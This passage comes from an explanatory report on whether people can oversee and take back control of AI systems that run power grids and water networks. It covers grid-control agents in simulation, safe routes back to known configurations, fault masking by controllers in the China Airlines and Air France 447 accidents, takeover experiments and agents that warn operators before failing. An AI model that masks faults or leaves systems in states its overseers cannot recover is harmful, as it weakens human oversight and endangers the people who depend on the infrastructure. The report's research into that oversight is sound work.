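An owner can stop the optimiser from using up the time operators need by setting that time as a constraint, like the minimum level in the water tank. For the power line, engineers would calculate the time to overheating after each likely fault and forbid any loading that leaves less than ten minutes. In the weather that the fixed rating assumes, the line could then carry about 75% of that rating. The owner of a 1,000-megawatt line would give up 200 megawatts compared with running it at 95%.

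With dynamic ratings, the same rule would allow about 98% on the 15°C day and 62% on the 45°C day. Operators would have ten minutes in each case, and the optimiser could still use the extra capacity in cooler weather. A fixed percentage would waste capacity on the cool day and leave operators too little time on the hot one.

Such a rule is harder to write for voltage. Albustami and Taha have developed a method that predicts how each possible event, such as the loss of a plant or the switching of a line, would affect the voltage at every protection relay in the following moments. It then looks for a fast correction that would prevent further trips. On a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, the method flagged every event that led to a second trip, and did so before the relays had time to act. It also identifies plants with too little data to be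 called safe, which is useful after Granada. The evidence comes from simulation, and the method would have to run often enough to keep up with operators who switch something every 25 seconds.

The panel wants grid operators to plan for rapid changes in voltage by keeping "sufficient and effective margins in dynamic reactive power resources", according to Enlit, an energy industry publisher. These margins could make operators' ordinary actions less likely to bring the grid to the point where a cascade starts in the following half hour, though people still would not have time to stop a cascade that lasts 24 seconds.

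Optimisation therefore shortens the time operators have to act when it saves money by using margin that would have delayed a failure, and no constraint protects that margin. A more heavily loaded line and an emptier tank are clear examples. The time need not shorten when the saving comes from elsewhere, as with the Swiss software's better forecasts, or when the owner leaves some of the newly found capacity unused. Even a shorter time may be harmless if staff can still act within it, or if an independent automatic device will act in time.

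AI makes the first case more likely because it can take over corrections that people would make too slowly, but there is still little evidence that owners have used it to run infrastructure closer to its limits. Even a ten-minute time limit rests on the assumption that the people on duty know which switch to use. In a configuration they have never seen, they may spend most of the ten minutes finding out.

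## Whether operators can understand and undo configurations AI chose

The best evidence on unfamiliar configurations comes from power grids, where researchers have trained AI to relieve overloaded lines by rearranging the connections inside substations, which engineers call topology control. Grid operators like it because it uses switches they already own, whereas changing a power station's output usually means paying its owner. Nearly all of this research takes place in simulators. It can show which configurations the software chooses and how much they differ from the ones operators know, but nobody has to take over in the simulations.

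Suppose lines A and B bring 600 and 400 megawatts into a substation, and lines C and D carry 700 and 300 megawatts away. C has a limit of 650, so it is overloaded. All four lines meet at one busbar. If an AI moves B and D to a second busbar and separates the two, everything that A brings in has to leave through C, and everything that B brings in has to leave through D. C then carries 600 megawatts and D carries 400. (In a real grid, the flows on A and B would shift too.)

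If demand has not changed, reconnecting the two busbars will send C back to 700 megawatts. If demand has fallen by a tenth, C will carry only 630 megawatts and the operator can safely reconnect them. Whether people can undo the AI's change therefore depends on demand at that time of day as well as on the switches.

### Millions of arrangements

*Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020) counts the possible arrangements of a substation. Each of n elements (lines, generators and consumers) can go on either of two busbars, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements. Swapping the two busbars makes no electrical difference, so only 2ⁿ⁻¹ are distinct. The paper then excludes any that leave one element alone on a busbar, or that put generators and consumers on a busbar with no line to the rest of the grid.

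A substation with four lines, a generator and a consumer can be arranged in 32 distinct ways. That falls to 25 after excluding the six that leave one element alone on a busbar and the one that puts only the generator and the consumer on a busbar. The test grid that Subramanian and colleagues used has 14 substations. Only seven of them can be arranged in more than one way, but together these allow more than 23 million configurations, some of which would split the grid into separate pieces.

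Large substations have far more possible arrangements. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) used a grid with 35 substations, on which an AI could choose from 66,918 changes, each to the arrangement of a single substation. Almost 98% of these changes were at one substation, which is about the number the formula gives for 17 elements.

Nobody could learn all these configurations, but operators may not have to. They need to recognise the ones the AI uses and have a safe way to move from those to a configuration they can run.

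### Finding a safe way back

Suppose an AI has changed five substations and then stops, leaving an important line at 80% of its limit. Undoing the change at substation X would add 30 percentage points to the line's loading, undoing the one at Y would subtract 25, and undoing the other three would make no difference. Undoing all five would leave the line at 85%. If the operators undo Y before X, the loading falls to 55% and then rises to 85%, but if they undo X first, it reaches 110% before falling to 85%.

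Five changes can be undone in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. In 60 of them, X is undone before Y, which overloads the line.

A computer can find a safe order for restoring the five substations without trying all 120. Each substation is either still changed or already restored, which gives 32 states, or 30 without the start and finish. On a real grid, the effects do not simply add up as they do in this example, so the computer has to simulate each state. To meet the N-1 criterion throughout the restoration on a grid with 186 lines, it would also have to simulate the loss of each line in each of the 30 states, a total of 5,580 cases. Software can do this, but a person could not do it in ten minutes, and the safe order can change as demand changes.

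There may also be no safe switching order. The AI probably left the reference configuration because a line was about to overload, and if demand is still high, all 120 orders end in that overload. The operators might do better to take over without changing the switches until the evening, or to reduce the output of a power station and then go back.

The number of steps matters because each one takes time. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli et al., 2025) defines the "Last Time To Decide" as the deadline minus the time an action takes. If a line will overheat at 12:20 and operators need two minutes for each of five changes, they must start by 12:10. If they also need eight minutes to find a safe order, they must notice the problem by 12:02. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology,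 describes switching at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Even routine switching there requires coordination with people on site for their safety, so two minutes per change may be optimistic.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

Much of what researchers know about the configurations AI chooses comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. Entrants train an agent, a program that chooses actions by itself, to operate a simulated grid for days or weeks without a blackout.

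The simulator, Grid2Op, usually advances in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives the flows, voltages and connections. It can rearrange a substation, connect or disconnect a line, or change the output of power stations. It may change only one substation per step, and must then wait, typically three steps, before changing the same one again. A line that stays overloaded for about three steps disconnects. The run ends if a consumer or generator loses its connection, or if part of the grid becomes an island. In some versions, a simulated attacker also disconnects lines more or less at random.

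Lehna and colleagues explain that an agent scores 0 if it survives as long as one that does nothing, and 80 if it completes every scenario. It can reach 100 by also keeping costs low, and falls towards −100 if it fails sooner than the do-nothing agent. The score therefore measures how well the grid runs while the agent controls it. Entrants earn no points for leaving the grid in a state that people could run, although a later variant added alarms for a human operator.

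### How far the agents moved

Subramanian and colleagues trained a neural-network agent on one difficult week and tested it on 1,000 weeks. The agent acted only when a line passed 95% of its limit. It got through 965 of the weeks in at least one of 14 to 40 attempts. Keeping the grid in its reference configuration, with everything on the first busbar, worked in 297 weeks. The comparison favours the agent because it had so many attempts, but a strict rule against leaving the reference configuration would have failed in most weeks.

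They listed the configurations in the agent's best run for each of the 965 weeks. Out of 23 million possible configurations, the agent used only nine, including the reference configuration. All but 12 of the runs stayed within the same four configurations. The agent usually changed one or two substations and never more than three. Subramanian and colleagues hope such software will suggest actions that operators are "unaware of or unaccustomed to", but operators could learn these nine configurations in an afternoon.

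However, the agent almost never returned to the reference configuration, because it did nothing while every line was below 95%. It returned in one run, and then left again. If it had stopped at the end of the week, operators would have taken over a changed grid in 958 of the 965 cases. The study did not test whether the grid could survive the loss of a line, so real operators might have rejected some of these configurations.

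Lehna and colleagues gave their agent a rule for restoring substations to their original arrangement. When every line is below 80% of its limit, the agent simulates restoring each substation that has changed, and restores it if the simulation favours doing so. They added the rule to an agent that already preferred actions that would keep the grid stable after the loss of a line, and its average score rose from 41.9 to 48.9. Restoring substations therefore helped the agent keep the grid running, at least when it could wait until the lines were lightly loaded. The result does not show what would happen if operators had to restore them at the evening peak because the AI had just crashed.

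That agent chose its actions without a neural network, by trying up to 508 possible changes in the simulator and taking one that kept the loading low. A version with a neural network found its actions faster, but its score of 49.1 was not significantly different statistically. In this test, then, deciding by a method that operators can follow, as Bainbridge wanted, had no measurable drawback except the extra computing time, which could become a serious problem on a larger grid.

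Lehna and colleagues also tracked one week in July, in which the agents moved up to three substations away from the reference configuration. Late in the week, the rule-based agent began switching back and forth, perhaps because loading was hovering around 90%, the level at which the agent started to act. Someone who took over then could have found a configuration only minutes old, and might not have known whether the agent would have kept it.

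The third agent chooses a target configuration for the whole grid instead of choosing one change at a time. In *HUGO*, Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024) ran a rule-based agent on a simulated grid with 118 substations and collected the 500 configurations it most often settled in, which their agent uses as targets. When a line passes 85% of its limit, the agent identifies the substations it would have to change to reach each target and simulates the result. It picks a target that would bring every line below 85%, then makes the changes one after another. Above 95%, it goes back to choosing single changes, and below 80%, it tries to return to the reference configuration.

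The average score with the targets was 41.3, compared with 37.1 for the earlier agent on the same grid. The median run lasted about 4.3 days instead of 3.4. An agent that did nothing lasted 19 hours.

| Agent | Substations in the grid | Starts to act when a line passes | Rule for returning | Distance from the reference configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 2020 | 14 | 95% of its limit | None | Usually one or two substations, at most three |
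| Rule-based, 2023 | 35 | 90% | Below 80%, if a simulation favours it | Up to three in the one week examined |
| Target configurations, 2024 | 118 | 85% | Below 80%, if possible | Usually one or two in the 50 most used targets, at most four |

These distances are shorter than the pessimistic argument implies. An operator can undo two changes in only two possible orders, and four changes in 24. The simulated grids were also most stable near their reference configurations, so an agent had to stay fairly close to them to score well.

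The design partly explains why the configurations were close to the reference. The 500 targets were configurations in which an agent had settled, and that agent already returned to the reference configuration when it could. All three agents also acted only when a line was heavily loaded. An AI that rearranged the grid all day to save money could move it much further from the reference, as could an agent stronger than these three, the newest of which dates from 2024. Mussi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning still struggles with large networks, and a national grid has many more substations than any of the three simulations.

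The third agent also creates a new problem for operators taking over. If it crashes after two of the four changes needed to reach a target, it leaves the grid in a configuration that nobody chose as a target. But the method could also make it easier to return to the reference configuration, because a program could plan a route there as it would to any other target.

Researchers could use the same simulator to measure how much time operators would have after an agent crashed, by stopping the agent at random moments, leaving the grid alone, and counting the minutes until a line overloaded. They could then repeat the test with a simple program that tried to restore the reference configuration. None of the three studies ran either test. The closest figure is the 19 hours the grid survived with no agent, but those runs started from the reference configuration, whereas an agent could crash just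 after rearranging a heavily loaded grid.

### RAND's simulated operators

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) does not support the claim that people cannot follow what AI does, because its simulated operators do not try to understand anything. RAND's statement that operators without AI "struggled to make sense of" the moves of those who had it is based on this working paper, so it is not direct evidence for that claim either.

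In the model, companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of consumers take turns choosing an amount. They choose at random, but amounts with a greater benefit are more likely. The probability of choosing an amount a is proportional to exp(T × u(a)), where u(a) is its benefit. A higher T makes the best amount more likely, but a bad one always remains possible. Companies with AI can choose any amount they are able to produce or use, while those without it can choose only amounts close to their current one.

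Suppose a power station is producing 100 megawatts. Without AI, its owner might choose an output from 90 to 110, so even a bad choice does little harm. With AI, the owner might choose anything from 0 to 500, and a rare bad choice can throw the whole system out of balance. The next company to act may be unable to make up for it.

Tapia and colleagues used a model to test four possible advantages of AI, with 50 runs for each level of adoption. Faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to pick the best option did not cause serious trouble. But as more companies acquired the fourth advantage, a wider range of options, more runs fell into a much worse equilibrium. Tapia and colleagues describe the companies without AI as a buffer, because they could make only small changes, which limited the damage.

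Restricting the AI to nearby options kept the system out of the bad equilibrium, but total benefit still fell short of the best possible value in the model. The shortfall was more than 60 times as large as in the runs with few AI users, but only about a fifth as large as in the bad equilibrium. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider, but still limited, range of options might do better.

The working paper has not gone through peer review. It uses one algorithm, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier study on which they based it. Their model also has no overloaded lines and no switching. The paper gives some support to limiting how much an AI may change at once, which would also leave operators fewer changes to undo. Studies of real operators are needed to find out whether people can understand the AI's choices.

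### What operators already do without understanding

Koster observed eight operators over two half-shifts in a TenneT control room for the Dutch 110 and 150 kilovolt grid. The operators constantly formed theories about the state of the grid and tested them against several separate systems. Their main tool was the "study", a simulation of what would happen if they changed the configuration or lost a component.

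In one case, an operator saw the loading of a grid branch rise to 110%. (TenneT's operators sometimes accept up to 120% of the N-1 limit for a while, which is only about 60% of the physical capacity.) He prepared a backup plan and checked the forecast, which showed no problem. When the loading reached 120%, he devised two ways to reroute the power and tested both in studies, but neither solved the problem.

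Koster also describes a senior operator who dealt with an unexpected overload by isolating part of the grid in a "pocket". The operator considered this a quick and dirty solution because it left the grid less able to cope with another fault. The operator searched the different systems for the cause only afterwards. The forecasts were of limited help because they ran only every one to three hours and did not explain why a problem would occur.

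Operators therefore already run a grid that they do not fully understand, at least for short periods. They can do this because they know what they have just changed and can use studies to predict the effect of the next change. After an AI stops, they would not know what it had just changed unless its actions had been recorded, but they could still predict the effect of the next change if the study software worked independently of the AI. This suggests a more modest standard than full understanding, in which operators can see how the configuration differs from the reference one and can test a change before making it.

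Two half-shifts are a small sample, and neither included an operator taking over from an AI that had been running the grid. TenneT has an AI tool, GridOptions, that proposes ways to avoid overloads, but it was at an early stage and operators made the decisions themselves.

GridOptions' designers treat simplicity as a goal. According to Koster, the tool tries to reduce loading both in normal operation and after the loss of a component. It also tries to limit how often operators have to switch, how many changes a configuration involves and how far apart successive configurations are. For example, one option might bring a line down to 85% of its limit by changing four substations, while another brings it down to 88% by changing one. An optimiser that minimised only loading would pick the first. Operators who can see both may well prefer the second, because they would have only one change to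 undo.

An owner could give the same preference to an AI with closed-loop control by adding a penalty for every substation that differs from the reference configuration. A penalty is more flexible than an approved list because the AI can still make an unusual change when the benefit is large. That flexibility also means a penalty can't guarantee that the system stays close to the reference configuration, so an owner who needs that guarantee would also have to set a maximum distance from it.

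### Explanations for approval and for takeover

Mussi and colleagues, who include staff from TenneT, RTE and two national railways, argue that simple explanations of an AI's choices often fall short because people have to accept them on trust. They want operators to be able to explore the options, for example by proposing an alternative and seeing how it compares. By doing this, operators would learn what the AI can do and when it is likely to be wrong.

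Mussi and colleagues also warn that operators may trust AI too much. In their example, an operator relies on the AI's recommendations during an emergency and neglects the manual action that would have relieved an overloaded line. An explanation that merely sounds convincing could make this mistake more likely. They want operators to be able to revert to manual control, but acknowledge that how much human oversight is feasible is an open question. Their article sets out research priorities and does not report an experiment on whether explanations help people take over.

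An explanation written to help an operator approve a plan may not help them take over after a crash. In the first water tank example, the controller's explanation for the low level might have been that electricity would be cheaper after ten o'clock. This is true, and it would help an operator decide whether to accept the plan. But after the crash, the operator needs to know that the tank will reach its minimum at half past eight and that starting the second pump will prevent this. The explanation includes neither fact, although the controller must have used something like them to make its plan.

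A useful handover note for a grid would list the substations that differ from the reference configuration, a safe order for restoring them, the line that would overload first, and any change the AI was about to make. The note would have to be short, because Koster found that operators under pressure sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading, and that extra information about longer-term matters got in their way.

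Researchers could test such notes by stopping an AI in a training simulator and asking operators to take over. One group would have the note, another an ordinary explanation, and a third neither. The researchers would measure how long each group took and how often it overloaded a line. They could separately ask the operators how much they trusted the AI, since an explanation might raise trust without improving the takeover.

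Until someone has run such tests, an owner could at least use software to check that operators have a route back to a stable configuration they know. A separate program would calculate this route every few minutes and store it where operators could reach it without the AI. The AI could enter a new configuration only if the program had already found such a route from there. If operators need four minutes to read and check the route and two minutes for each change, a route with three changes takes ten minutes. One with five takes 14, which would exceed a ten-minute limit even if every step were safe.

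The stored route would be most reliable when demand changes slowly and every line on it is available. If lightning disconnects one of those lines just before the AI stops, the operators have to test a new route themselves while the flows are still changing.

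## What happens when control passes suddenly to a person

A stored route back helps operators only if they know that they are in control and what state the equipment is in. In the first minutes after a sudden handover they may know neither, especially if the controller had been compensating for a fault nobody had noticed.

### A leak that stays hidden for fifteen hours

Suppose a controller adjusts the valve feeding a water main to keep the flow at a meter downstream at 500 cubic metres an hour. Each percentage point of opening lets in 10 cubic metres an hour, so the valve normally stands at 50%. A leak then starts between the valve and the meter, and grows by 30 cubic metres an hour every hour. The controller compensates by opening the valve three points an hour. Engineers have limited the controller to 95%, so it can do this for 45 ÷ 3 = 15 hours.

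The meter reads 500 for the first 15 hours, and anyone who watches only the meter will think the main is healthy. After that, the controller cannot open the valve any further, and the reading starts to fall. A low-flow alarm set at 450 would sound after 16 hours and 40 minutes, when the leak would already be as large as the customers' normal supply.

If control passes to a person during those hours, the result depends on the setting stored in the manual station, the panel or screen from which an operator sets the valve by hand. If it still holds the 50% that somebody entered months ago, a takeover at hour 15 would close the valve from 95% to 50%. The main would then receive 500 cubic metres an hour and lose about 450 through the leak (somewhat less in practice, because the pressure would drop), leaving 50 for customers. The operator would appear to have caused the failure by taking over.

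Control engineers avoid the jump with bumpless transfer. While the automatic controller is in charge, the manual station keeps copying its output, so at hour 15 the station also holds 95% and the valve stays where it is. The same technique works in the other direction. Many controllers calculate their output as

u = K × e + I

where e is the present error, K is a fixed multiplier and I is a term that has built up from past errors. If the operator hands back a valve at 80%, and K × e comes to 10 points, the controller starts with I at 70 so that its first output is also 80%. A learned controller may have no such term to reset. Its owner can instead limit how fast the output may move after a transfer, and Google designed its cooling controller to avoid sudden changes at that moment.

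Bumpless transfer does nothing about the leak, however.

| Hours since the leak began | Valve opening | Supply just after handover, manual station at 50% | Supply just after a bumpless handover | How long the rest of the valve's range can offset the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 350 | 500 | 11 h 40 min |
| 10 | 80% | 200 | 500 | 6 h 40 min |
| 15 | 95% | 50 | 500 | 1 h 40 min |

The last column assumes the operator may open the valve fully and keeps opening it. A manual station holds the valve's position but does not control the flow, so if the operator leaves it alone, the supply starts to fall at once and the alarm sounds 100 minutes later. Handover therefore ends the masking of the leak, but an operator who sees a normal reading and a steady valve has no obvious reason to look for one.

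### An autopilot that ran out of control

Something very similar happened to a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific on 19 February 1985. *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reconstructs it almost second by second. The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board when its outermost right engine lost power, leaving more thrust on the left than on the right. A pilot would mainly use the rudder to correct this, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel left, up to a limit of 22.9 degrees.

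| Time | Control wheel | Share of the autopilot's limit | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 31% | Almost level |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 87% | Almost level |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 100% | Starts to roll right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 96% | Banked 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 87% | Banked 64° right; captain disconnects the autopilot |

The wheel returned to the centre within four seconds of the disconnection, which removed the autopilot's correction, as happened when the valve closed to 50%. The aircraft was already nearly on its side. It rolled over and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain could not tell which way up he was until the aircraft came out of the cloud, and he regained control at about 9,500 feet. The forces tore off parts of the tail, but only two people were seriously injured.

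The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. If the captain had been flying by hand, he would have had to turn the wheel further and further, and would probably have realised that something was pulling the aircraft to the right.

The investigators concluded that the accident probably happened because the captain was preoccupied with the engine and failed to monitor his instruments. They listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. For 67 seconds after the autopilot reached its limit, he concentrated on the falling airspeed while the instrument beside the airspeed indicator showed the growing bank. The flight engineer forgot to close an air valve, and tried to restart the engine 11,000 feet above the maximum altitude for a restart. The investigators did not think fatigue explained the captain's errors, although it was after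 two in the morning in Taiwan. The same engine had lost power on two other flights that week, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and continued the flight. The autopilot made the accident more likely by masking the problem, but a crew could still have prevented it.

The aircraft's training manual described a better way to hand over, in which pilots adjusted the rudder until the control wheel was roughly central before disconnecting the autopilot. The autopilot would then have been holding almost no correction, so disconnecting it would have changed little. The equivalent in the leaking main would be to open a second supply until the valve had returned to about 50% before taking over.

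### An autopilot that disconnected without warning

Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its airspeed readings began to disagree, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected immediately, at 02:10:05. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were flying the Airbus A330 at night, near its maximum altitude and speed.

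When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was in level flight and its engines and control surfaces still worked. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigators, the designers of the safety procedures expected a crew to steady the aircraft, recognise that the speeds were unreliable and set a suitable nose angle and thrust. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply while struggling to level the wings. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. After 46 seconds, a warning sounded that the wings were about to stall, meaning that they would meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. The aircraft had already stalled when the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection,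 and all 228 people on board died.

The faulty speed readings lasted at most 61 seconds on any display, so the crew spent most of the descent dealing with the consequences of the handover after the fault that triggered it had ended.

The BEA found several ways in which the automation made their task harder:

- The flight controls switched to a different mode when the autopilot disconnected, so the aircraft responded differently to the stick in roll.
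- The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the screens listed only the results, such as the loss of the autopilot. No message named the cause.
- An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning.
- Guidance bars on the main display vanished and came back, and at times they directed the pilot to raise the nose.
- The stall warning cut out when the measured speed was very low, because the computers then rejected the readings it relied on. Lowering the nose could restart the warning and raising it could silence it, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

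Other causes lay with the crew and their training. The co-pilots noticed that the speeds were wrong but never called for the procedure written for that fault. Neither had practised it at high altitude or flown by hand there. They did not tell each other clearly what they were trying to do. In the earlier incidents that the BEA examined, almost all the crews that heard a stall warning also found it surprising and irrelevant, but the known incidents had not taken aircraft far from their flight paths.

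This accident is a problem for anyone calculating a human-recoverable envelope. Any reasonable calculation would have put the aircraft inside its envelope at 02:10:05, because it had a trained crew, a written procedure and working controls. But the calculation would have assumed that the crew would recognise the fault. Owners of AI-run plants make a similar assumption when they take their response times from drills that staff know are coming.

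### Experiments on taking over

Accident reports cannot show how often takeovers fail, because they cover the few that go badly and leave out those that go well. Experiments can at least compare people who have been relying on automation with people who have not.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, asked people to make navigation decisions for a car journey. An expert system, an older kind of AI that follows written rules, gave them one of five levels of help, from none to full automation, in which it made every decision. The system then failed, and they had to decide alone. People who had used full automation took longer than those who had worked without help, while intermediate levels impaired performance less. Those under full automation still noticed the relevant information but understood it less well. Endsley and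 Kiris attribute this to the change from working on a problem to watching. Participants had used the system only during the experiment, so fading skills can hardly explain the result.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that more automation improved performance when it worked and worsened performance when it failed. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. An advisory tool that recommends which pump to start already selects actions, so requiring a person to approve each one may avoid some of the dangers of closed-loop control but still leave operators slow to take over.

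The largest body of evidence concerns cars. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The typical average was a little under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if the car alerted them by sound or vibration, or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Times also varied more between drivers in conditions with slower averages. An owner who plans for the average response will therefore make the largest errors in the situations where people are slowest.

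### From cars and cockpits to control rooms

The three-second figure from the driving studies does not apply to a power grid or a water network. A driver who looks up sees most of what matters through the windscreen, while a grid operator has to piece it together from several screens. The studies also mostly time the first response, which may be quick but wrong, as on flight 447, where the co-pilot announced within seconds that he had the controls.

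These results seem a safer guide to the direction of the effects on grid operators than to their size. Distraction probably slows operators too, and recent practice probably helps them. Operators have some advantages over drivers, since they are trained professionals who work in teams, and many of their systems change over minutes or hours. However, both aircraft also had trained crews of several people. Neither autopilot had learned its behaviour from data, so the accidents are evidence about handover in general rather than about AI.

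Recent research in grid control rooms provides only a little evidence about how people handle a sudden takeover. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports on a questionnaire answered by 15 Nordic grid operators, who said that a more volatile grid needs more active balancing and regarded automation as essential. They also worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need, partly because they had already coped with outdated systems and too many tools. Like Koster's observations at TenneT, the questionnaire gives good reasons to listen to operators before automating their jobs, but it did not measure how well anyone took over.

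Skill loss could matter more in a control room than in a car because the knowledge takes so long to acquire. In their proposal for an AI assistant, Marot and colleagues write that an operator who moves to a different system can need months of study to learn it. They also say that less experienced operators have to reason slowly, concentrate on one part of the problem and may miss new information. Bainbridge's out-of-practice experts might go back to working that way. None of the studies described here followed operators for long enough to measure this.

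None of the failures described so far was an infrastructure outage that began with a handover from a learned controller, and no such case is widely known. The danger therefore lacks its most direct evidence. But the absence of a known case is weak grounds for confidence that handovers are safe, because learned controllers still have so little authority. Suppose ten networks had each used one for three years, and each had a 5% chance a year of a serious failed handover. The chance that none would have had such a failure is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Companies may also keep small failures to themselves, or record that a pump ran dry but not that the software had stopped an hour earlier.

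### A competition for agents that raise the alarm

If an AI could recognise that it was about to fail, people would have time to prepare. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, tested this in a version of the simulated grid competition that attracted 100 participants. As before, agents had to keep a grid running, but for 24 separate weeks with roughly one simulated attack a day on a power line. The agents could also send an alarm to an imaginary operator, naming which of three areas was in trouble.

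An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed. The ideal was 35 minutes, which the organisers thought an operator would need to study the problem and make an informed decision. An alarm that named the wrong area lost a third of its points. An agent lost 200 points if the grid failed without a valid alarm and earned 100 for completing the week, so it could not gain by failing on purpose. Alarms made up 30% of the final score.

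To stop agents from sending alarms constantly, the organisers gave the operator an "attention budget" of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, so an agent that had used up the budget had to wait 16 hours before it could send another alarm.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. These nine alarms came 15 to 45 minutes before the failure. Only one earned full marks, and the scores of the other eight are consistent with alarms that named the wrong area. In six of the other seven failures, an alarm came about ten minutes before the failure, too late to count. In the seventh, an alarm came 75 minutes before, too early to count.

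The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 alarms for eight failures over the roughly 130 simulated days it survived. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then dealt with, but after most alarms an operator would have seen nothing happen. Marot and colleagues judge that neither agent was yet trustworthy enough.

In one week, the runner-up raised its alarm too early and had no budget left for another alarm. It then made a long series of changes, apparently without a plan, that moved the grid far from its reference configuration, and the grid failed. An operator called in just before the failure would have had to deal with an unfamiliar configuration and an imminent failure at the same time. The winner got through the same moment with four actions, nearly completed the week, and gave 20 minutes' warning before it failed.

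The organisers also attached a simple alarm to two basic agents and tested them in 24 month-long scenarios. The alarm sounded when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warning of 14 failures with the agent that took no action, but only 10 with the agent that searched for good actions. A better alarm, which also simulated the loss of each line that the attacker might target, raised the figures to 21 and 13.

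The more capable agent's failures were harder to predict because it often solved the problems that set off the alarm, and when it failed, the reasons were more complicated. This is related to masking, because a controller that copes with most faults leaves fewer simple signs that it is about to fail. The agents' failures were failures to manage the grid, and an alarm of this kind would not warn of a software crash.

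No real person took part in the competition, so an alarm changed the score but did not bring anyone in to take over. The competition therefore tested whether software can predict its own failure, not whether 35 minutes is enough time for a person to take over.

### Making a sudden handover easier

An owner can detect masked faults by monitoring how much the controller is compensating, much as Bainbridge proposed, without needing software that predicts its own failure. In the leaking main, an alarm could sound when the valve was ten points further open than expected for the demand. It would sound after 3 hours and 20 minutes, more than 11 hours before the controller reached its limit. The alarm needs a reasonable estimate of where the valve should be, because a hot day can also open it by ten points.

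On the China Airlines flight, an alarm set at 80% of the autopilot's limit would have sounded by 10:13:10, while the aircraft was still almost level. The captain would have had at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit. A display alone might not have been enough, because the control wheel already showed how much correction the autopilot was using and pilots did not routinely check it. Too many alarms would not help either, as the noise in the cockpit of flight 447 suggests. Monitoring control effort could not have warned that crew, because ice blocked the pitot tubes within seconds.

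A gradual transfer gives the person time to notice a mistake. The plant can blend the two commands:

valve opening = (1 − w) × automatic setting + w × manual setting

with w rising from 0 to 1 over ten minutes. If the automatic setting is 95% and the manual one is 50%, the valve closes by 4.5 points a minute instead of all at once. After two minutes the customers' supply has dropped from 500 to 410 cubic metres an hour, the low-flow alarm has sounded, and the operator can halt the transfer. If nobody reacts, the valve still ends up at 50%. Blending is also impossible if the AI has crashed, and unwise if staff suspect that an intruder controls it. In those cases an independent regulator could hold the flow steady while people work out what has happened, though it would go on masking the leak unless it too had an alarm.

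When an AI hands over control because it has rejected its sensor readings, the first message on the screen should give that reason. "Level sensors A and B disagree; pump control is now manual" would help an operator more than a list of everything that has switched off. The crew of flight 447 had to work out the cause from such a list, even though the computers had already detected it.

Practice has the most support, but the accidents show that it can fail. The China Airlines captain had handled an engine failure on 11 simulator flights during his initial training, but he still left the autopilot connected when a real engine failed. The co-pilots of flight 447 had trained for unreliable speeds a few months earlier, but in a scenario with different symptoms. The BEA points out that crews in simulators more or less know which failure is coming, so they do not experience the surprise that disrupts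 their thinking in a real failure. This is another reason to hold unannounced drills at an AI-run plant. The drills should start from plant states that the AI has actually produced and include the alarms that a real failure would set off.

Staff are unlikely to get enough practice from real failures. If an AI stops unexpectedly four times a year and five teams share the shifts equally, each team will deal with one less than once a year on average. Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in every shift would provide far more practice, but it would lose some of the savings the owner bought the AI to make.

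## Whether companies and regulators will keep the limits in place

Manual practice, spare capacity and limits on what the AI may do all cost money every day. They help only when the AI stops and leaves the infrastructure in a bad state, which may not happen for years, and they often protect people who had no part in deciding whether to pay for them. A company can believe in these protections and still gradually give them up.

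### Who pays for margin and who benefits

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reserve costs a utility €10,000 a day, or €3.65 million a year. Without the reserve, there is a 5% chance each year that the AI will stop while the system is in a state from which the staff cannot recover it. The outage would cost the utility €5 million and its customers €200 million.

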